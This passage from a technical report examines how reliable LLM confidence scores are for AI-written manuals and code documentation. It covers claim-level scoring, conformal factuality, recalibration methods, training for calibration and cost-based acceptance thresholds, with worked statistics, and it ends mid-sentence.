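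A company can make that distinction by defining "correct" more narrowly, for example as "contains no wrong safety-critical value", and measuring calibration separately for that definition. Serious errors may be rare, which makes them hard to measure. If one accepted document in 1,000 has such an error, an engineer who grades 600 documents has about a 55 percent chance of finding none.

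## What does a 95 percent score mean for a whole technical document?

A score of 95 percent on a manual could mean that the whole manual has a 95 percent chance of being free of errors, or that each claim in it has a 95 percent chance of being right. A claim is a single checkable statement, such as a torque value or the name of a parameter. If each of a manual's 100 claims has a 95 percent chance of being right, the manual contains five errors on average. Neither meaning covers steps the manual leaves out.

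### What can be wrong in a technical document

| Kind of error | Example | Can a check of each written claim find it? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | A manual describes a relief valve that the pump doesn't have | Yes, with a reliable source |
| Wrong value or unit | 25 lb·ft in place of 25 N·m | Yes, if the source gives the value |
| Inconsistency between sections | The tank holds 40 litres in section 2 and 45 litres in section 7 | Yes, if a source gives the volume; otherwise someone has to compare the sections |
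| Code that fails | An example in an API reference calls a method that doesn't exist | Sometimes, but running the code is more reliable |
| Missing step | A procedure doesn't tell the technician to cut the power before opening a cover | No |

For code, *SOK* (2025) also lists wrong parameters and mismatched return types. An API reference can have these errors in both its descriptions and its sample code.

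Documents written from sources can also distort what the sources say. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about a possible US ban on TikTok and asked them questions a reporter might ask. When the tools made errors, they often described a source in ways its text didn't support or presented someone's opinion as fact. Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. A regulatory report would have the same problem if it presented a manufacturer's estimate as a test result.

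### Why a score on written claims misses omissions

Claim scores can't detect a missing step, because there is no claim to score. If a shutdown procedure has ten steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 90.4 percent. If the model leaves out the step that cuts the power, the procedure becomes more dangerous, but its score rises to 91.4 percent, the chance that the remaining nine steps are all right.

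A company can ask for a separate completeness score, but the checker then needs to know what the document should contain, perhaps from a manufacturer's procedure or a regulator's list of required sections.

Models that make fewer false claims may also leave more out. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) graded coding assistants on 15 questions and deducted marks separately for invented information and for omissions. On average, 58.3 percent of a model's answers contained invented information. Grok 4 had the lowest rate, at 40 percent, and the highest overall score. Three other models each invented information in seven of 15 answers, but they scored lower overall and lost most of their marks for omissions.

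Omissions are especially dangerous in safety procedures. Michigan Tech's *Proceed with Caution* (2026), a presentation for laboratory and workplace safety staff, warns about confidently written procedures that are mostly right but lack critical controls. It adds that busy reviewers tend to correct the style of such drafts instead of checking each step against the site. Both points are practitioners' warnings rather than measured results.

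### From one claim to a hundred

If a document has n claims, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, then

P(no errors) = pⁿ

The table shows how quickly this probability falls.

| Number of claims | No errors, if each claim is 95% likely to be right | No errors, if each is 99% likely | Needed per claim for a 95% chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
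| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99.49% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 99.74% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 99.95% |

A hundred claims can fit on about one page. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), short biographies written by ChatGPT averaged about 155 words and 35 separate facts. At that density, 450 words contain about 100 claims. Manuals may have a different density, but most are much longer than a page.

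The target in the last row is also hard to verify. A model that is right on 99.95 percent of claims makes about one error in 2,000 claims, so an engineer would have to check thousands of them to distinguish it from a model that makes twice as many errors.

### When errors are not independent

Errors in a document often have a common cause, such as an outdated source, but this doesn't change the average number of errors. With 100 claims and a 5 percent error rate per claim, the average is 100 × 0.05 = 5.

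The chance of at least one error, on the other hand, can be anywhere between 5 and 100 percent. At one extreme, all the errors occur together, so 5 percent of documents are wrong in every claim and the other 95 percent are perfect. At the other extreme, every document has exactly five errors. Independent errors are close to this second case, with a 99.4 percent chance of at least one. In general, if claim i is wrong with probability eᵢ,

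largest eᵢ ≤ P(at least one error) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

where the upper limit can't exceed 1. The upper limit gives a safe target for any document. If each of 100 claims has an error rate of at most 0.05 percent, the document has at most a 5 percent chance of containing an error, even if the errors are dependent.

In practice, errors seem to cluster. Hagar and colleagues found errors in 12 of 40 answers, or 30 percent. The faulty answers averaged 4 errors each for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, which implies about 36 errors. If those errors had been spread at random across the 40 answers, about 60 percent of the answers would have had at least one. These figures are rough because the sample is small and only one person marked the errors.

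One reason errors cluster is that a model's earlier errors can cause later ones. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with long answers that a program can check exactly. The tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of code and replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement. When 15 percent of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, only about half of the later items were right.

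This pattern could mean that some questions are harder than others. To test this, the researchers edited the earlier part of the DNA answers and had the models regenerate a later letter. Each correct letter depends only on the input, so the edits didn't change the right answer. Adding errors to the earlier part still made the later letter less likely to be right, and correcting errors made it more likely to be right, though by a smaller amount. The size of the effect may differ in manuals, which are less repetitive. Min and colleagues also found that facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning.

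When errors cluster, a smaller share of documents contains any errors, but each faulty document has more errors. A reviewer who finds one wrong value should therefore check the rest of the document more closely.

### Scoring a document claim by claim

A reviewer can't tell from a single document score where to look for errors. Claim-level scoring addresses this by having software split the text into claims and score or verify each one. For example, "The relief valve opens at 8 bar and needs a yearly test" contains two claims, and either could be wrong. The software can then combine the results if the company needs a single number for the document.

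FActScore popularised this approach for measuring accuracy. Min and colleagues had people split model-written biographies into facts and check each fact against Wikipedia. Sentences were too coarse to check as a whole, because 40 percent of ChatGPT's mixed supported and unsupported facts. Wikipedia supported 42.5 percent of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3 percent from ChatGPT and 71.5 percent from PerplexityAI, which had access to a search engine. These models are now old, but the method is still in use. It gives every fact equal weight and doesn't penalise omissions.

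*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that adds a confidence score for each claim. A model first rewrites an answer as claims of at most 15 words, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense on its own. The system then scores each claim by how often it appears in other sampled answers, by a verifier's confidence in it, or by a weighted average of the two. Finally, it corrects the scores using graded examples.

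For GPT-4o, the ECE was 0.006 on trivia questions but 0.412 on questions designed around common misconceptions. The questions may not explain the whole difference, because the trivia scores used only agreement between samples and the misconception scores used only the verifier. Despite the low ECE on trivia, the claim scores there had an AUROC of 0.62 and a Brier score of 0.208, both worse than the model's uncorrected answer-level scores (0.77 and 0.163). Both question sets have short answers, so the study provides little evidence about manuals.

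Amit and colleagues provide more relevant evidence on long answers. For many models, the AUROC within a single answer was between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The scores distinguished right from wrong more reliably for larger units, such as a whole row of a matrix, than for single values. Scores can therefore help identify which documents or sections need attention, but not which torque value is wrong. Having the models write out their reasoning made the answers more accurate but the scores worse at ranking errors.

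Developers can also train a model to state its confidence as it writes. *LoVeC* (2025) does this for each sentence of a long answer, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) does it for each claim. With either approach, developers still have to work out how to combine the scores.

Suppose a manual has 99 claims with a score of 0.99 and one safety-critical claim with a score of 0.50. There are three common ways to combine them:

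| Method | Result | What it estimates, if the claim scores are calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.985 | The expected share of claims that are right |
| Minimum | 0.50 | The highest possible chance that all claims are right |
| Product | 0.185 | The chance that all claims are right, if errors are independent |

This manual's mean score passes a threshold of 0.95, even though the manual has at least a 50 percent chance of containing an error. The minimum score is better for rejecting documents. If it is below 0.95, the chance that the document is error-free is also below 95 percent. But a high minimum isn't enough to accept a document, because 100 claims that each score 0.96 could still contain four errors on average.

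### Conformal factuality

Another approach is to remove doubtful claims until what remains meets a stated guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from graded examples. To allow an error rate of at most α, the method works as follows:

1. Collect n graded outputs, split them into claims and score each claim.
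2. For each output, find the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are right.
3. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and choose the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. In each new output, remove every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off and merge the rest into a text.

The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is right) ≥ 1 − α

With 50 graded outputs and α = 0.05, the method uses the 49th-lowest cut-off, because 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49. A new output's own lowest safe cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions relative to the graded ones. The 49th-lowest cut-off is therefore high enough in at least 49 of 51 cases, or 96 percent.

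This guarantee covers the whole remaining text rather than each claim separately, so readers don't need to multiply probabilities. The scores don't have to be calibrated, and the cut-off may be far from 0.95. But if the scores rank claims poorly, the method has to remove many correct claims to get rid of the wrong ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 outputs from each of three datasets. Before any claims were removed, about 25 percent of the biographies were free of errors. Removing about half of the claims raised this to about 80 percent. On questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. Removing a tenth had a similar effect on mathematics problems.

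Meeting a 95 percent target can mean removing many more claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the method to answers that combine evidence from several rounds of search. They used two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, on three question sets. After filtering, 95.8 to 97.2 percent of the answers had no unsupported claims, up from 56 to 76 percent. But only 4 to 31 percent of the claims remained, and 49 to 90 percent of the answers were empty.

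The guarantee counts an empty answer as correct, so it differs from an accepted error rate. In each of the six tests, at least 2.8 percent of all answers had an unsupported claim, and at most 51.4 percent had any content. Among answers with content, the error rate was therefore at least 2.8/51.4, or 5.4 percent, in every test. In the test where 9.7 percent of answers had content, it was at least 29 percent. A company that released the answers with content would miss a 5 percent error target even though the method had met its guarantee.

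Two features of this study may have made the results worse. Each cut-off was based on only 30 graded answers, so a 95 percent target meant using the strictest of the 30. The scores measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved text, and a claim with one wrong number can be very similar to the correct one. The model that wrote the answers also graded them, so the reported error rates are uncertain.

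The guarantee holds only if the new outputs come from the same mix as the graded ones, the grading is right, and the final merging step does not add or change any claims. It is also an average over possible sets of graded outputs. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 outputs in half, using one half to set the cut-off and the other to test it, the share of error-free outputs had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

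Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested outputs that differ from the graded ones in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* They set cut-offs using claims written by GPT-4 and applied those cut-offs to text from other models. The share of error-free outputs could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones. Including enough false claims in the graded data brought the share back to the target but left many more outputs empty.

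Removing doubtful claims can also leave a procedure incomplete. If a torque value is removed, the procedure is missing a step, whereas a biography is still useful without a birth date. The guarantee can still hold for the incomplete procedure, because every remaining claim may be right. It would be safer to keep the doubtful claims in the draft and mark them for a reviewer.

### Evidence from technical writing and code

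This report has no measured error rate for whole technical documents that score 95 percent or more. A direct test would score several hundred manuals or procedures and compare the scores with a full expert review. None of the studies above does this, and neither do the closest studies of technical writing and code. Sánchez's audit, for example, scored answers to questions about documents.

*On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) measured the error rate of individual statements in generated specifications. A model used existing source code to write requirements, which describe what the software does. Human reviewers checked 114 requirements that the model had labelled as implemented and found that seven (6.1 percent) were not. The error rate was 10.3 percent for student projects and 1.8 percent for Mattermost, a large messaging platform. The difference may be due to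 Mattermost's better code, but errors may also be harder to spot in a more complex system.

If errors were independent and the error rate were 6.1 percent, a specification with 50 requirements would have about a 4 percent chance of being free of such errors. Of the Mattermost requirements, 98 percent were right, but they still contained one false statement. These figures don't show whether a confidence score would have identified the seven errors.

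The evidence about confidence scores is more direct for code. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that models were overconfident about whether their code was secure. Their scores for whether the code worked were even less well calibrated, for every model and at all six settings for how randomly the model picks tokens. Using agreement between repeated samples as the confidence score gave a lower ECE on security, about 0.07. Running the sample code in a manual is a better check than any of these scores, although Stroebl and colleagues found that tests can pass faulty code.

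*Generative AI for Technical Writing* (De Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen, 2025), the study closest to ordinary technical writing, compared a human reviewer with an automated judge. It used 72 responses about Nokia's documentation for Network as Code, a product that lets software control network functions. The responses, some of them complete documentation pages, came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Mistral model, all now old. A professional technical writer marked the errors in each response, and GPT-4 separately graded its correctness.

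The association between the two sets of grades was only 0.27, where 1 is the strongest possible. The judge gave almost every response either 0.25 or 0.75, while the writer's grades were spread more widely. Neither grade is a confidence score, but the weak association suggests that a company should be careful about replacing a reviewer with a judge.

The writer and the judge disagreed about an omission in one response. GPT-4 gave a code example for attaching a device to a network slice, a reserved part of a network, but didn't mention that the slice must already be active. The writer gave the response full marks because the question asked only for an example and the prerequisite mattered only for a full documentation page. The judge gave it 0.25, the grade for a response with major errors, even though its comment described the answer as correct. Whether the omission counts as an error therefore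 depends on whether the response is a reply to a question or a page in a manual.

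## Can confidence scores be corrected?

A company that has graded a model's outputs can use the grades to replace each raw score with one closer to the measured share of correct outputs. This correction usually doesn't make the scores better at separating right outputs from wrong ones. Training can also improve this separation, although the gains are often smaller on tasks unlike those in the training data.

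### Recalibration on graded outputs

Recalibration uses a function to turn raw scores into corrected ones. An engineer grades a sample of outputs, called the calibration set. Software fits the function to the sample's scores and grades, and the system applies it to every new score. The language model doesn't change. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) names Platt scaling and isotonic regression as the two most popular methods. Temperature scaling is a simpler version of Platt scaling.

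Temperature scaling works on the logit of a score, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), which is the logarithm of the odds of being right. It divides the logit by a number T, the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability:

corrected score = σ(z / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The software picks the T that makes the observed grades most probable. A T above 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling all scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it.

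With T = 2, the correction takes the square root of the odds. A raw score of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. The square root of 19 is 4.36, so the corrected score is 4.36/5.36, or 0.81. A corrected score of 0.95 requires raw odds of 19² = 361 to 1, or a raw score of about 0.997. If the model writes whole percentages, only a score of 100 percent can pass a 0.95 threshold after this correction.

No temperature can lower a score of 100 percent, because its odds are infinite. The software first has to replace it with a slightly lower number. With T = 2, 99.9 percent becomes 97 percent and passes the 95 percent threshold, while 99 percent becomes 91 percent and fails. This matters for models that often write 100, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

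Temperature scaling needs little data because it fits only one number, but it can't correct every score. It can move a score towards 0.5 but never past it. If outputs with a raw score of 0.95 are right only 40 percent of the time, no temperature gives the correct value.

Platt scaling adds a second number, which shifts all the logits up or down:

corrected score = σ(a × z + b)

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Suppose outputs scored 0.95 are right 70 percent of the time and outputs scored 0.70 are right 40 percent of the time. Platt scaling fits both with a = 0.60 and b = −0.91, and an output then needs a raw score of about 0.998 to get a corrected score of 0.95. The method fails when the relationship between raw scores and accuracy doesn't follow this S-shaped curve. If most graded outputs have scores between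 0.6 and 0.8, they largely determine the curve, which may then be wrong at 0.95.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It finds the function f that minimises

Σᵢ (f(sᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and f may never fall as the score rises. The result is a staircase. For the ten graded drafts in the first section, the two drafts at 0.40 get a corrected score of 0. The drafts at 0.70 were right more often than those at 0.95, so the method merges these two groups and gives all eight drafts 7/8, or 0.875. None of them would pass a threshold of 0.95.

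Isotonic regression needs more data near the threshold because each step depends only on the outputs within it. Measuring a share of correct outputs near 95 percent to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 450 graded outputs with similar scores. With less data, the top step is unreliable. If the ten highest-scoring outputs in the calibration set are all correct, they get a corrected score of 1.0. But even if a quarter of such outputs were wrong, all ten would be correct about 6 percent of the time.

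Guo and colleagues compared these methods on older image and text classifiers. On a network that sorted images into 100 categories, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5 to 1.3 percent, using 5,000 images to fit the correction. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE only to 5.0 percent. An extension of Platt scaling with about 10,000 parameters overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.5 percent. On film reviews, isotonic regression gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling (1.7 versus 2.6 percent). Guo and colleagues had to fit isotonic regression separately for each category, so these results may understate how well it corrects a single score.

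All three methods assume that new outputs resemble the calibration set. A correction fitted to pump manuals may be wrong for API references.

### What recalibration cannot change

Temperature scaling is a strictly increasing function of the score, and so is Platt scaling when a is positive. In these cases, correction doesn't change the ranking of outputs or the AUROC. In the example above, a corrected score of 0.95 corresponds to a raw score of 0.997. The company could have accepted the same outputs, with the same errors, by setting a threshold of 0.997 on the raw scores.

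In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen model on medical exam questions. They wanted a threshold at which 75 percent of accepted answers would be right, but even answers with a score of 1.0 were right only 66.6 percent of the time. Temperature scaling compressed the scores to a range from 0.38 to 0.62. This made them less overconfident, but the top answers were the same, so still only 66.6 percent of them were right.

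Correcting the scores also leaves ties in place. If a model often writes 95, as GPT-5.2 does, a correction might change all of these scores to 0.81, but a threshold would still accept either all of those answers or none. Isotonic regression can also create new ties, as it did for the ten drafts.

If a company chooses its threshold directly from graded data, recalibration changes the threshold's numerical value but not which answers pass it. Recalibration is still useful when someone needs the number itself, for example to calculate the expected cost of an error or to compare scores from two models.

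Corrections that use more information than the score can change the ranking. Multicalibration might lower the scores of pump drafts from 0.95 to 0.80 while leaving those of German drafts at 0.90, so the German drafts would rank higher. Temperature scaling can also reorder answers to different multiple-choice questions if it acts on the probabilities of all the options. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.70 and each of the three other options 0.10. For another question, it gives its answer 0.65 and the only other option 0.35. With T = 2, the first score falls to 0.47 and the second to 0.58. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes temperature scaling as preserving the ranking, but this refers to the ranking of options within one question.

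### Corrections without graded outputs

Grading takes expert time, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model, whose token probabilities are usually better calibrated than those of the chat assistant made from it. In one version, BaseCal-ReEval, the assistant writes an answer, the base model computes a probability for each token of that answer, and the score is the average of these probabilities. This requires running both models. A second version, BaseCal-Proj, needs less computation. It is trained to convert the assistant's final-layer activations into approximations of the base model's, and computes the probabilities from those. Training needs up to 10,000 questions but no graded answers.

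The main test covered three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five sets of short questions. The average ECE was 0.370 for the assistants' own token probabilities, 0.186 for BaseCal-Proj and 0.164 for BaseCal-ReEval. Temperature scaling with graded answers did better than both methods, at 0.087. Results also varied widely between question sets. With Llama 3.1 8B, BaseCal-Proj had an ECE of 0.039 on trivia but 0.313 on another set.

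BaseCal-Proj transfers well. When Tan and colleagues applied corrections for Llama to question sets they hadn't been fitted to, the ECE of temperature scaling rose by 0.089 on average, while BaseCal-Proj's hardly changed. Even so, these figures imply that temperature scaling still had the lower ECE after transfer, at roughly 0.15 compared with 0.20 for BaseCal-Proj.

Tan and colleagues also measured the accuracy of accepted trivia answers at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. BaseCal-Proj was more accurate than the original token probabilities at every threshold. However, the comparison doesn't control for how many answers each method accepted. Any method that lowers overconfident scores accepts fewer answers at 0.95, which can raise accuracy even if the method is no better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. BaseCal also needs access to the weights of both models, and they didn't test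 it on long texts.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that scores from base models were poorly calibrated for models that reason at length. In their own method, the model answers each calibration question twice, and the software records a 1 if the answers agree and a 0 if they don't. Isotonic regression then uses these values in place of grades. If 200 answers have similar token probabilities and the second answer matches in 140 cases, those 200 answers get a corrected score of 0.70. After calibration, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

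A second version trains a small classifier to predict agreement from the model's activations, then corrects the classifier's output in the same way. The table shows averages for nine open models with up to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics and short factual questions. In the last column, the calibration questions differed from the test questions in language or dataset.

| Score | ECE, familiar questions | AUROC, familiar questions | ECE, unfamiliar questions |
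|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.655 | 0.175 |
| Token probabilities, corrected by agreement | 0.069 | 0.647 | 0.134 |
| Classifier, corrected by agreement | 0.083 | 0.685 | 0.110 |
| Agreement with 100 new samples per question | 0.090 | 0.836 | 0.074 |

Correcting the token probabilities reduced the ECE by about two thirds on familiar questions but didn't improve the ranking. The AUROC fell slightly, which is consistent with the ties that isotonic regression creates. The correction helped much less on unfamiliar questions. When Zollo and colleagues fitted it on one mathematics set and applied it to another, the ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.140. The classifier improved the ranking a little and transferred better. A version trained on real grades did better than both on familiar questions, with an ECE of 0.051 and an AUROC of 0.732.

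The method calibrates scores to agreement, not correctness, so errors that a model repeats can still get high scores.

### Training models to give better scores

Training can add new information to a score about which outputs are right. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families to predict whether an answer was correct. They used about 20,000 graded answers, with 2,000 set aside for temperature scaling. About 1,000 examples were enough to beat simpler methods, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

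The predictors also worked on unfamiliar tasks. Calibration was similar across subjects, although the training data contained almost no social science, and predictors trained on open-ended questions worked on multiple-choice ones and vice versa. A predictor built on Mistral ranked Llama 2's answers better than one built on Llama 2, so a company could train an open model to score the outputs of a closed one. The predictors partly learn which topics are difficult. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with unrelated wrong ones but kept the grades, the predictor was worse but still useful. A score based only on the topic can't distinguish a right torque value from a wrong one in the same manual.

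More recent methods change the reward in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score, in a method called RLCR:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, stating 0.70 earns 0.49 points on average and stating 0.95 earns 0.43. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, stating p earns p² points on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

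Not every proper scoring rule works here. With a logarithmic penalty, the model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. An honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn −0.19 points on average, while a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR and with ordinary training on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. The ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with ordinary training on these questions, and 0.21 and 0.46 on six unfamiliar question sets. When the models were trained on mathematics instead, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on familiar problems and from 0.49 to 0.25 on unfamiliar questions. Accuracy on the familiar tasks stayed within a percentage point of ordinary training. An ECE above 0.2 on unfamiliar tasks is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory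 answers.

Luo and colleagues train the ranking directly, because a threshold depends on it. Their method, RLSR, pools 1,536 answers and ranks them by stated confidence. A right answer earns a weight and a wrong one loses it:

weight ≈ −ln(1 − r)

Here r is the share of the pool ranked at or below the answer. The weight is 0.69 for an answer in the middle of the ranking and 3.0 for one at the 95th percentile, so confident errors count the most.

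The table shows the error rate among the most confident tenth of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, calculated from the accuracies Luo and colleagues report.

| Training method | Trained on multi-paragraph questions: familiar | Unfamiliar | Trained on mathematics: familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.0% | 40.9% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| Ordinary | 54.5% | 47.4% | 27.8% | 53.6% |
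| RLCR | 46.5% | 46.5% | 23.3% | 42.7% |
| RLSR | 34.0% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 41.5% |

RLSR had the lowest error rate in every column, but its scores were less well calibrated than RLCR's on the familiar tasks (an ECE of 0.24 against 0.05 on multi-paragraph questions). On unfamiliar tasks, its advantage over the untrained base model was only 3 to 4 percentage points. None of the error rates is close to 5 percent, partly because the models are small and the questions are hard.

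After RLCR training on multi-paragraph questions, the model gave a confidence score of 0.95 or more to only 1.4 percent of its answers on the 1,273-question medical exam test, or about 18 answers. Five of them were wrong. With RLSR, about 38 answers had a score of 1.0, and eight were wrong. These samples are small, so either true error rate could be as low as 10 percent, which is still twice the 5 percent target.

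Both RLCR and RLSR require access to the model's weights, as well as answers that a program can check. A company that uses a commercial model can't apply them, but it can still recalibrate the scores using its own graded outputs, or ask for them differently, for instance by presenting the model's answer as the user's. Luo and colleagues say their method doesn't yet cover open-ended text, which makes up most of a technical manual.

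## How should a threshold be chosen?

The costs of reviews and errors determine how many errors a company can afford. Graded outputs then show which threshold keeps errors that rare.

### Weighing the cost of a review against the cost of an error

Suppose reviewing a draft costs r, and an error in a released draft costs L. If a draft has probability p of being right, releasing it without review has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Releasing it is cheaper than reviewing it when

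(1 − p) × L < r, which means p > 1 − r/L.

The threshold is therefore t = 1 − r/L. This is a form of the reject rule of C. K. Chow, whom Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, credit with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejections. With a review cost of $50, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Cost of an accepted error | Threshold |
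|---|---|
| $50 or less | None; release everything |
| $200 | 0.75 |
| $1,000 | 0.95 |
| $5,000 | 0.99 |
| $50,000 | 0.999 |

A threshold of 0.95 is right only if an accepted error costs 20 times as much as a review. If a review costs $50 and an error costs $1,000, releasing a correct draft without review saves $50, while releasing a wrong one costs $950 more than reviewing it. The loss is 19 times the saving. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for wrong answers, where t is the threshold, and this is also 19 when t is 0.95.

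The rule assumes that p is the true probability of being right, so the scores must be calibrated near the threshold. It also assumes that a review catches every error. If reviewers catch only a share c of errors, the threshold becomes 1 − r/(cL), because each review prevents less damage. With c = 0.8 and L = $1,000, the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.94.

Terven and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on Qwen3-14B, an open model. Like the penalty from Kalai and colleagues, their scoring gave zero points for a refusal and made answering worthwhile only when p exceeded t. They estimated p from the model's P(True) scores, corrected with 500 graded trivia answers. On a different set of factual questions, these estimates were not good enough, and the same rule earned fewer points than refusing every question would have. A separately trained model that selected which answers to release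 did better, but still earned less than refusing everything.

### Choosing from graded drafts

A company can use graded drafts to compare costs without treating the scores as probabilities. An engineer grades a random sample, sorts it by score, and calculates the coverage (the share of drafts accepted) and the error rate among accepted drafts at each possible threshold. Plotting this error rate against coverage gives the error-coverage curve, which researchers call the risk-coverage curve.

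The table shows four points on such a curve for an invented sample of 600 drafts. The upper bound is the highest accepted error rate compatible with the sample at 95 percent confidence. The cost is based on assumed values of $50 per review and $1,000 per accepted error.

| Threshold | Accepted | Coverage | Errors | Accepted error rate | Upper bound | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 120 | 20% | 1 | 0.8% | 3.9% | $25,000 |
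| 0.97 | 240 | 40% | 4 | 1.7% | 3.8% | $22,000 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 50% | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% | $24,000 |
| 0.90 | 420 | 70% | 21 | 5.0% | 7.1% | $30,000 |

The cheapest threshold is 0.97, even though the observed error rate at 0.95 is only 3 percent. Lowering the threshold from 0.97 to 0.95 releases 60 more drafts without review, and five of them are wrong. The company saves $3,000 on reviews but loses $5,000 to errors. The cost rule applies to the additional drafts that a lower threshold would release, because the average error rate over all accepted drafts can be low even when the rate among the additional drafts is high. At 0.90, the total cost is the same as for reviewing all 600 drafts.

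If a company can't put a price on errors, it can set a maximum error rate and look for the threshold that gives the highest coverage without exceeding it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse problem, which is to set a minimum coverage and look for the threshold that gives the fewest errors. This suits a company whose reviewers can handle only half of the drafts, which in the example would have to use a threshold of 0.95 whether or not a 3 percent error rate is acceptable.

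To keep the error rate at or below 5 percent, one could choose a threshold of 0.90 based on the observed rates. But these rates come from a sample, so the true rate could be higher. A safer choice is 0.97, the lowest threshold in the table for which the upper bound on the error rate is below 5 percent.

### How many accepted documents does someone have to grade?

Suppose an engineer grades 300 accepted documents and finds nine errors, as at the 0.95 threshold in the table. If the true error rate were 5 percent, a sample of this size would contain 15 errors on average, but it would contain nine or fewer about 6.5 percent of the time. Because that is more than 5 percent, nine errors are slightly too many to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 5 percent, though eight would be few enough.

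The exact binomial bound applies this reasoning to any sample. For k errors among n accepted documents, it is the error rate b that solves

Σⱼ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, for j from 0 to k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j documents out of n, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low, which is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. The left side is the probability of finding k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. For nine errors in 300 documents, b is 5.2 percent.

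With no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048 and 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051, an engineer needs 59 accepted documents without an error to show that the error rate is below 5 percent. Each error found increases the number needed:

| Errors found | Accepted documents needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |
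| 9 | 311 | 2.9% |

These numbers refer to accepted documents only, so at 50 percent coverage, a random sample needs about 118 drafts to include 59 accepted ones. The engineer also has to fix the sample size in advance, because grading more documents until the result passes makes it more likely that a threshold with too many errors will pass by chance.

A good system can easily fail the test if the sample is near these minimum sizes. If the true error rate is 1 percent, a sample of 59 accepted documents contains no errors only about 55 percent of the time. If the true rate is 3 percent, a sample of 300 contains eight errors or fewer only about 45 percent of the time. A company that expects an error rate close to its target should therefore plan for a much larger sample.

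Very low error rates are hard to verify. If an accepted error costs $50,000 and a review costs $50, automatic release pays only if fewer than 0.1 percent of the released documents are wrong. Showing this at 95 percent confidence requires checking 2,995 accepted documents and finding no errors. For documents this critical, reviewing every draft may be more practical than looking for a threshold.

Some software uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a simpler formula:

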